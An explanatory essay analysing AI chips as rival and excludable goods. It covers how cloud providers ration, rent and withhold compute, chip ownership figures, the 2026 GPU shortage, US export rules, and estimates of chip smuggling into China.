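# Rivalry and excludability of AI chips: how cloud providers can allocate or withhold compute

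## AI chips, cloud providers and the claim that compute can be withheld

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and the companies that hold those chips rent much of their capacity to others over a network. Governments already try to use compute to steer AI. The United States restricts exports of the strongest chips, and both it and the United Kingdom fund computing time for academic researchers. The case for such policies rests partly on the claim that compute is much easier to withhold than data or algorithms. A chip can do only so much work at a time, and its holder controls the cables leading to it, so the holder can let some people use it and keep others off. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument using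 two terms from economics, rivalry and excludability.

### Chips, clusters and the companies that run them

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists of a vast number of simple calculations that can run at the same time. The general-purpose processors in ordinary computers are poorly suited to this work. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, cites an estimate in *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* that the American company Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called the tensor processing unit (TPU) and Trainium respectively. Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chip" only for high-end products meant for data centres, which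 excludes the gaming cards in home computers.

Developers of large models need many chips at once. In training, a model learns from a large body of data, and developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations. The largest runs use thousands of chips that continuously exchange intermediate results. A set of AI chips joined by a fast network to work on one task is called a cluster. Sastry and colleagues cite a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division announced in 2023. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. After training, the model still needs chips for inference, the work of answering users' requests. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs thousands.

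A compute provider is a company that runs AI chips in data centres and lets customers, or its own teams, use them. Some providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, sell a full range of computing services. Smaller ones, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, sell only compute for AI. Customers usually rent chips by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

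Most AI developers rent computing power, largely for practical reasons. A large enough data centre can cost several billion dollars and requires permits and a large supply of electricity. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for big chip orders. New generations of chips appear every year or two, so a buyer's stock ages quickly. Some chips, such as Google's, have typically been available only through the designer's own cloud. The OECD also describes deals in which a cloud company invests billions in an AI developer that agrees to use its data centres. When Amazon invested a further $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner.

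Developers' need for compute has also grown faster than most of them could have built capacity to meet it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. To own that capacity, Anthropic would have had to start construction well before it knew how much it needed.

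### Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip sales and data centres, has the best public figures on who owns AI compute. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls the hyperscalers, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

Chips differ in speed, so the estimates use a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are rated speeds, and performance on real work may differ.

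Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were not yet running, because installation takes weeks or months. Google held about 5 million, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both owned very little of that hardware and rented the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and other companies, which are counted as its owners.

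Not all of the 71% is for rent. Meta, with roughly a tenth of the world's compute, had no cloud business when Epoch AI published its ownership figures in April 2026. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and the rest serves its own research laboratory and products such as search and advertising. Companies can also rent out compute they built for their own use. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus 1 for its own models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

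Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) count by location instead, and report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. Neither figure measures how much computing Chinese companies do on chips that others hold abroad.

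### Four kinds of good

Economists classify goods by two properties. Rivalry means that one person's use of a good leaves less of it for others at the same time. Excludability is the degree to which someone can be kept from using a good, at a cost that makes the effort worthwhile. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| | Exclusion is easy | Exclusion is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
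| **Not rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: a weather forecast on the radio |

A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, even though one more viewer would take nothing from the others. At sea, each fish one boat catches is lost to the other boats, but it is hard to keep boats out.

This classification took several decades to form. Paul Samuelson began it in 1954 by separating private consumption goods from collective ones. By his definition, quoted in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, one person's consumption of a collective good "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". This covers rivalry but not exclusion. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Richard Musgrave with the first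 definition of public goods by both properties, in 1969, and traces the four-cell table to a 1973 book by Musgrave and Musgrave. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom made common-pool resources a separate category. Although Musgrave paired the two properties, Sastry and colleagues, like many textbooks, cite Samuelson when they call rivalry and excludability the key attributes of a private good.

The Ostroms also treated both properties as matters of degree. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) explains that, in their view, whether a good is excludable depends on the technology and institutions of the day and is not fixed by the nature of the good. For example, an open television broadcast is a public good because anyone with an aerial can watch it, but the same programme becomes a club good once the broadcaster scrambles the signal and sells decoders.

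Sastry and colleagues claim that compute has a "high degree" of both rivalry and excludability, which puts it close to bread in the table. If excludability depends on technology and institutions, this placement needs to be supported by facts about how people get access to chips and through whom, and most of their argument consists of such facts.

### The argument in five premises

Sastry and colleagues make their case in two paragraphs and two notes, without numbering the steps. Set out in order, it runs as follows.

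1. A chip's throughput is finite. While one user occupies some of its computing power, nobody else can use that same computing power.
2. Anyone who wants to run computations on an AI chip must either possess the chip or rent the right to use it from whoever possesses it.
3. The possessor controls the chip's network connection and power supply, and so can keep others off it.
4. If an intruder, someone whom the possessor has not authorised, gains access anyway, the possessor can expel the intruder once it has detected the intrusion.
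5. Monitoring energy and compute use can detect the intruder.

Conclusion: compute can be allocated to particular actors or uses, or withheld from them.

The reasoning behind premise 3 is physical. A user's instructions reach a chip through cables and switches, and Sastry and colleagues hold that whoever possesses that equipment naturally has both the right and the ability to decide how it is set up. The possessor can unplug the network cable or cut the power, though they add that operators generally rely on finer software controls at the point where users enter the network. They slightly qualify their claim about possessors, writing that whoever holds a chip "generally" keeps the ability to shut others out. They are more confident about intruders, writing that hackers can "theoretically" get in but that the possessor can "easily" remove them once they are detected. They give one sentence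 in a note to the claim that monitoring could detect them.

Excludability alone would let a provider withhold compute, just as a streaming service can refuse a subscriber even though its films never run out. Rivalry matters for allocation because chips have finite throughput. When demand exceeds supply, a provider cannot sell a chatbot company the chip-hours it gives to a climate researcher, so deciding who gets compute also means deciding who waits or goes without. If compute were rival but not excludable, users would crowd one another out, as people fishing in open waters do, and nobody could choose among them.

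The premises are about possession, which is not quite the same as ownership. Epoch AI attributes chips to companies informally and notes that outside investors or the building's developer may own part of a cluster. Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. Premise 3 applies to whoever can reach the power switch, which in such cases may not be the company that signs the customer's contract.

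On this argument, the power to exclude others belongs first to whoever possesses the chips. A government that does not run the chips itself has to work through those who do, by law or by agreement. Sastry and colleagues hold that concentration makes compute more excludable. A likely reason, given the ownership figures, is that an instruction to five companies would cover most of the world's supply. Whether anyone should give such an instruction is a separate question. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), by Sastry's co-authors Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, warns that the same power can be used to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

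### Restricting actors and restricting uses

As Heim and colleagues restate the conclusion, access to AI chips can be granted or withdrawn for specific actors or specific uses. Public subsidies can work either way. A government can offer computing time to academics and start-ups, or it can offer time for work on climate change or public health, whoever does it. Whoever allocates the chips needs to know who the user is in the first case and what the computation is for in the second.

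To withhold compute from an actor, a provider has to know who its users are. The American export rules of October 2022, which barred sales of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations, depend on the buyer's identity. For rented compute, the equivalent is the know-your-customer check, also used in banking, in which a company verifies who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. The name on an account is not enough if the account belongs to a subsidiary or to a reseller with its own customers. Heim and colleagues would apply these checks only to direct purchasers of large amounts of compute, which would exempt almost all ordinary consumers.

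To withhold compute from a particular use, a provider has to know what the chips are being used for. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the models were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not deny anyone access to compute, but it illustrates the problem. A provider can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but it cannot tell from that estimate which threshold applies, because that depends on the customer's data.

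Providers ordinarily see little of what customers run on their chips. According to Heim and colleagues, a data-centre operator knows how many chips a customer uses, their type, when the customer uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. Providers can use this information to work out some things about what a cluster is doing, a practice known as workload classification. For example, a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while one that is training a model typically reads data stored locally. This difference can help providers distinguish training from inference, but it would not show whether a model is being trained to design vaccines or pathogens.

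A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is computing, or the reverse. A provider that has verified a customer's identity down to its ultimate owner may still not know that the customer has switched from permitted to forbidden work. A provider that could inspect every computation might see only routine language model training and fail to notice that the company behind the account was one it had to refuse.

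## Rivalry: why computing time given to one user is lost to others

A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model has to be in memory before the chip can run it. Nobody can save an idle hour of computing time for later.

These limits allow an exact definition. Suppose several users share a chip for a period of length *T*. If the chip's peak rate is *R* and user *i* performs *n<sub>i</sub>* operations, then

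*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ *R* × *T*.

If the chip has memory *M* and user *i* occupies *m<sub>i</sub>* of it, then at every moment

*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ *M*.

An AI chip is rival because it can perform only so many operations and move only so much data in a given time, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. An H100 can perform about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour, though real workloads get fewer because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data.

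A trained model, unlike computing time, can be copied without taking it from its original holder. It consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, which are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as non-rivalrous. Ten companies can hold the same weights at once, but they cannot all use the same chip-hour, so they need chips for each copy to run all ten at the same time.

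### Rivalry, scarcity and congestion

A good is scarce when people want more of it than they can get at the going price. But chip-hours would be rival even in a glut. When another viewer enters a half-empty cinema, the film is not used up, but one fewer seat is left for others. A chip-hour is like the seat. If a provider has 500 idle chips and rents out 400, only 100 remain, whether or not anyone else wants them.

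When supply runs short, rivalry can take the form of congestion. A provider that lets too many users onto the same chips may refuse nobody, but everyone's work finishes later.

Excludability is separate from rivalry. If a university let anyone on campus use its cluster without an account, the chips would be just as rival, but the university would not control who used them.

### Chips that several users share

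Computing time given to one user is lost to others even when several users share one chip. The simplest way to share a chip is to divide its hardware. Nvidia's larger data-centre chips can be split into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processing units and memory. Seven customers can then work at once without slowing one another down, but each has only about a seventh of the chip.

Another method is time-slicing, in which the chip switches rapidly between tasks, as an ordinary computer does between programs. Each user seems to have the whole chip but gets only part of its time. Two jobs that would each keep the chip fully busy take at least twice as long when they share it.

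Reserved chips are unavailable to other users even when they sit idle. A customer that reserves 100 chips for a year and uses 60 keeps the other 40 from everyone else. A rented chip therefore has to count as in use whenever a customer holds the right to use it. The customer can reduce the waste by subletting the idle chips, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some renters have done so.

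Batching, or processing several users' requests together, is the hardest case for the definition of rivalry. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each fills 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. The chip needs about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights, but less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. If twenty users have requests waiting, the chip can read the weights once and compute a token for each of them, so the twentieth user adds almost nothing to the time.

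Many users can share the model weights in a chip's memory without slowing one another down, but each conversation also needs its own memory for intermediate results. If each conversation takes half a gigabyte and 10 gigabytes are left after loading the weights, the chip can hold twenty conversations, and the twenty-first user has to wait or use another chip. More memory would raise this limit, but at around 300 users the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights from memory, and each further user would slow the rest.

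Even with batching, two users cannot have the same operations or the same memory, and Sastry and colleagues need only this narrow version of the premise. Batching weakens a looser version, in which every additional user takes something noticeable from the others.

### How much pooling saves

Alibaba Cloud has measured how many chips a provider can free by sharing them better. Its Model Studio is a marketplace where customers send requests to many models, some of them rarely used. If each model has its own chips, those chips sit idle when nobody is using that model. Particle.news' *Alibaba Cloud's Aegaeon Cuts Nvidia GPU Needs by 82% in SOSP Paper* reports that 17.7% of the allocated chips handled only 1.35% of the requests.

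Alibaba's Aegaeon system assigns chips to models token by token. After a model produces a token, the scheduler can give the chip to another model with requests waiting and return to the first one later. This works only if switching is fast, and Particle.news reports that Aegaeon cuts switching delay by 97%. One chip can reportedly serve up to seven models this way.

Alibaba Cloud tested Aegaeon for more than three months on dozens of models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, the number of Nvidia H20 chips needed to serve them fell from 1,192 to 213. The company has since put the core of the system into regular use in Model Studio (Alibaba Cloud, 2025).

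The 979 chips that Aegaeon freed had mostly been idle. Users' requests still required roughly as many operations, but far fewer chips now performed them, with much less spare capacity. Pooling therefore removes waste but makes a burst of requests for one model more likely to delay requests for another.

An 82% saving is possible only where chips are idle most of the time. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts demand in each region and adjusts the number of copies of each model to match. In a test on a week of Microsoft's traffic, with four models, three regions and more than 10 million requests, the system used 25% fewer GPU-hours. The 82% and 25% savings have different baselines, so they are not directly comparable. Large training runs probably have less idle time to recover, since they keep all their chips busy for weeks.

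How the freed capacity is used depends on demand. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had quadrupled the throughput of the workloads behind Copilot, its AI assistant, since the start of the year, and that it had made more capacity available to customers of Azure, its cloud business, partly through efficiency gains. Customers bought that capacity within the quarter, and demand still exceeded supply.

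### How providers ration chips

When customers want more chip-hours than a provider has, the provider must choose among them, most visibly by price. Customers who need chips immediately rent them "on demand" at a posted hourly rate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and arranges some rentals, says providers rarely change this rate, but raise it when nearly all their chips are in use. Nebius, for example, raised its on-demand rates for four types of Nvidia chip by between 17% and 21% on 1 October 2026, as Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*.

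Reservations make up most of the market by value, with contracts that last from a few months to five years. AI developers sign the longest ones, often for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or more. Other customers cannot use the chips until the contract ends, however much they would pay. Amazon also sells shorter prepaid reservations, which it calls Capacity Blocks. According to IntuitionLabs, their price rose from $5.19 to $5.97 per H100-hour between August and October 2026.

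Cloud companies also set quotas, which cap the number of chips an account can rent at once. A customer that wants more has to ask for a higher limit, so a quota can limit even a customer willing to pay the full price.

Providers can earn some money from leftover computing time by renting it out as interruptible or "spot" capacity, which they may take back at short notice. Spot capacity is normally cheap, but in early 2026 SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for spot access to a single Nvidia B200 at Amazon.

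Finally, a provider can serve itself first. In January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company first uses new GPUs to meet growing demand for its own products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). It then supplies its research teams, and "the remainder" goes to Azure customers. Azure's revenue had grown by 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood said growth would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

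Microsoft also turns some customers away, because the same GPUs cannot serve Copilot and an Azure customer at full capacity at the same time. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes the chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling analysts in October 2025 that he felt better the day after each refusal, because Microsoft had to fund its own research and models.

### The shortage of 2026

SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected newer chips to push down the price of the H100, which dates from 2022. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

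Prices were still high in the autumn, although the figures vary by measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual rentals, at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53.

Over a longer period, posted prices rose most for the newest chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median on-demand price of GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The mix of chips on offer changed over those two years, which may explain part of the rise. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips.

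Demand for Microsoft's Azure continued to exceed supply in the quarter that ended in September, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that Azure's revenue still grew by 48% to $33.17 billion, even though some outside providers had delivered capacity late.

The shortage showed signs of easing in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". Other price data from the same period are mixed. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the newer B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Chip-hours would remain rival even if a glut ended the scarcity, because an hour given to one user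 would still be lost to others.

### A supply test in American export law

In January 2026 the United States wrote a similar concern about supply into its export rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department considers applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions. Previously, the department presumed that it would refuse them.

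The rule covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It sets separate limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, below the limit of 21,000.

Several of the conditions protect supply for American customers. The seller must certify, with supporting data, that filling Chinese orders will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for use there. This applies to all the seller's advanced chips, not only the model it wants to export. The seller must also certify that production for China will not divert factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. Without that condition,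 a company could avoid delaying American H200 orders by making fewer of its newer chips.

The bureau also caps the combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau at half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. A company that has delivered a million H200s in the United States could therefore send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap applies even when chips are plentiful, because the bureau also wants to keep China's computing capability below that of the United States. The conditions on delay and factory capacity, by contrast, make sense only if a chip or production slot that goes to one buyer is lost to another.

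*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* argues that sellers may struggle to meet the supply conditions credibly. Chip factories were already running at full capacity, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was meeting only about a third of the demand for its advanced chips. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in January 2026. It could export these without using new factory capacity, provided no American customer was waiting for them. Once the stock ran out, each H200 would need production capacity that other chips could use.

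### What it costs to refuse a customer

Idle time cannot be stored, so the cost of refusing a customer depends on how full the provider's cluster is. Suppose a provider has 1,000 H100s and rents them out at $2.74 per chip-hour, the transaction price from October. A new customer wants 400 of them for 30 days, or 288,000 chip-hours, worth about $789,000.

If half the cluster is empty, the provider has room for this customer. By refusing, it loses the $789,000 and saves only about $29,000 in electricity, assuming 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips (about 367,000 kilowatt-hours for the job) and eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The provider has to pay for the chips and the building either way, so the refusal costs it about $760,000. Nobody else gains any computing time, because 500 chips were already free.

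If the cluster is full and other customers are waiting, the provider must make one of them wait longer to accept a new customer. Refusing the new customer costs nothing if the next in line pays the same price. If the next in line offers $2.60, the provider loses 14 cents per chip-hour, or about $40,000 in total. Even removing an existing customer can be fairly cheap, apart from any contract penalty. If the 400 chips stand empty for two days before the next customer starts, the provider loses about $53,000.

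According to SemiAnalysis, cloud providers had spare chips before late 2025 and competed on price to keep them busy, but by the spring of 2026 they could choose their customers and dictate terms. Turning away certain customers at a government's request therefore costs a provider little during a shortage and much more during a glut, when it also has more reason not to look closely at who is paying.

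### Why stolen computing time can be missed

Rivalry also makes stolen computing time easier to notice than stolen model weights. The owner of copied weights can go on using the original as before, but a program run on someone else's chips takes operations and memory that the owner could have used. If the cluster is full, an authorised job will run more slowly or fail to start. Even if there are enough spare chips that nobody has to wait, chips that should be idle will draw more power.

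An intruder can still escape notice by using very little computing time, or by using chips that nobody is monitoring. In a large pooled service, where demand changes from minute to minute, a loss of 1% may look like ordinary variation. A customer that has reserved 100 chips and uses 60 may not notice if someone else uses the other 40.

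## Excludability: what it takes to keep someone off a chip

A provider that discovers someone using its idle chips still has to remove that person and keep them from returning. Excludability is a matter of degree. At some cost, an owner can guard almost any good and a determined outsider can get past almost any guard. A good is highly excludable when its owner can guard it cheaply and an outsider would have to spend a lot to get past the guard.

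Black-market prices give a rough idea of how excludable AI chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips to China since October 2022. Buyers there can still get them, but smuggled chips sell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In one reported case, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. For buyers with that much money, the restrictions mainly raise the price of chips.

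A government or company may want to keep someone from owning a chip, from using one, or from having what it produces. Export controls restrict ownership. A cloud provider that closes an account restricts use, whoever owns the chips. Neither measure can recall a trained model once a copy has left the data centre. Sastry and colleagues' claim that a holder can easily keep unauthorised users off its chips is about use. Much of the evidence against this claim concerns ownership or output, so it shows limits on what a government can achieve by withholding compute, but not that holders lack control of their own chips.

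### Compute compared with data, algorithms and talent

Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of an AI model and its inputs, based on judgement rather than measurement. They rate compute high, algorithms low, and data, trained models and talent (the people who build the models) medium.

Data and algorithms are hard to control mainly because they are easy to copy. A company can keep a dataset or an algorithm secret, but once it publishes one, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Governments then have to rely on copyright, contracts and criminal law, which work poorly across borders. Such rules may also disadvantage law-abiding and domestic developers while foreign or criminal ones carry on.

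In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The arithmetic fits on a page, and anyone who has read the page can program a computer to do it. The government would have had to control every reader to restrict RSA, whereas restricting a chip only requires controlling the machine.

The contrast with chips is weaker for unpublished information. Sastry and colleagues expected leading developers to become more secretive about their algorithms, and noted that OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in 2023 than about GPT-2 in 2019. An algorithm that only a few employees know may be as hard for outsiders to get as a chip. But a single leak or theft can permanently end that exclusion, whereas a provider can still cut off someone who is already using its chips.

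With talent, a government can refuse a researcher a visa, but civil liberties rightly limit how far it can control where people work and what they think about.

### Possessing, renting and smuggling

According to premise 2, anyone who wants to run computations on an AI chip must possess it or rent the right to use it. Read literally, this leaves out students who use a university's cluster for free, engineers who use their employer's, and intruders. The students and engineers still need the holder's permission, so the premise holds for them if "rent" covers any permitted use.

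Smuggling is consistent with the premise, because whoever buys a smuggled chip possesses it. But it weakens the policy conclusion, because a government that cannot control who possesses chips cannot rely on the possessors to exclude the people it wants kept out. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

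Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer. To estimate diversion, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer models, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, and nobody has shown publicly that they went to China.

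Epoch AI reduced these figures to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI allows for investigators having detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate, 600,000 at 25%, and just under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling closely.

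Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, against 530,000 from the diversion data. The two figures are fairly close but not fully independent, because some cases appear in both sets of evidence.

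The median estimate is that China acquired about one smuggled H100-equivalent for every two that it imported legally or made itself. Export controls have therefore kept many chips out of China but have not stopped determined buyers. The estimate doesn't count chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

### Doing without a chip of one's own

Many people benefit from AI chips without possessing or renting any. A business can pay to use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers. The model's developer can still exclude that business by refusing it access, but the developer often rents its chips from another company. For example, Amazon can cut off Anthropic's access to Amazon's chips, while Anthropic decides who gets an account for its models.

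A developer gives up even this control when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download. Users can compress a model with 70 billion weights to half a byte per weight, or 35 gigabytes, which fits on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. A model with 8 billion weights compressed the same way takes up 4 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls work less well for small deployments when weights are available, and note that cheap further training can make a released model less safe. Large deployments are still easier to restrict because they need many data-centre chips.

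A company can also use a strong model to train its own, a practice known as distillation. It sends the strong model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Its model gains some of the strong model's abilities with much less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation among the loopholes in rules based on training compute, because a distilled model can stay below a threshold that the original exceeded.

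American developers such as OpenAI have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

A company that distils a model still needs chips to train the new model and serve it to users, so withholding compute limits how large that model can be and how many people can use it. To prevent the distillation itself, the original model's developer would have to notice the suspicious requests and refuse to answer them.

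### When the owner of the chips does not own the building

Premise 3 assumes that whoever possesses a chip controls both its network connection and its power supply. In colocation, two companies share that control. One owns the chips and installs them in a data centre that the other runs. The data centre operator supplies electricity, cooling and guards, while the chip owner sets up the machines and decides who gets an account.

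The owner of the chips and the operator of the building that houses them can both stop the chips, but only the owner can easily cut off a single user. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips in someone else's building and rents them to ten customers. It can close one customer's account remotely without affecting the other nine. The building's operator doesn't control those accounts. It can cut the power or the outside connection, but this would normally affect all ten customers and might breach its contract with the owner. A government that wants to remove one customer therefore has to work through the owner, and can use the operator only to shut everything down.

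### Chips resold abroad

Resale transfers all the control described in premise 3 to a new holder, often in another country. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few major distributors supplying a large network of small resellers scattered around the world. After several sales, the original seller may not know who has the chips.

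The law covers part of this gap. Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what a reseller's customers do only if they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They cannot escape responsibility by ignoring warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business, because American rules require them to investigate. American export law also applies to foreign resellers. The Commerce Department can fine them, but an arrest usually requires extradition, and inspectors may need a foreign government's help to see a company's records or enter its buildings.

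Inspections can fail too. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the Supermicro indictment, the accused had already shipped the real servers to China. They allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with fake labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check whether the equipment runs. They also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline that would be hard to meet if the chips were secretly in China.

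### Sale and rental

A seller makes one decision about a chip, while a provider that rents it out can keep making new ones. If a chip lasts five years, its sale hands over about 43,800 chip-hours at once. A one-month rental hands over about 720, and the provider can then refuse to renew. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, made this comparison in a submission to the US Commerce Department:

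| | Chip sold abroad | Compute rented out |
|---|---|---|
| **Country** | The seller controls the first destination but not later transfers | The provider can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction |
| **User** | The seller can check only the first buyer | The provider can keep checking who the customer is |
| **Purpose** | The seller has no control after the sale | The provider can see how much compute a customer uses, which indicates the scale of the project |
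| **Later changes** | The seller cannot limit or end use | The provider can limit or end use at any time |

Heim and Egan concluded that the government should use this flexibility to restrict particular customers, not whole countries. They warned that a blanket ban would push Chinese customers towards less regulated providers and encourage China to build its own capacity. The American rule of November 2026, which requires licences for some data centres serving Chinese companies, goes further than they recommended.

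Ending a rental does not undo the work already done. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days to train a model, and the provider cuts the customer off on day 20. The provider withholds the last 240,000 chip-hours, but the customer may have saved the partly trained weights and can finish training elsewhere. If the provider acts only after day 30, the customer has the whole model. The power to end a rental at any time is therefore most useful when the provider learns of a problem early.

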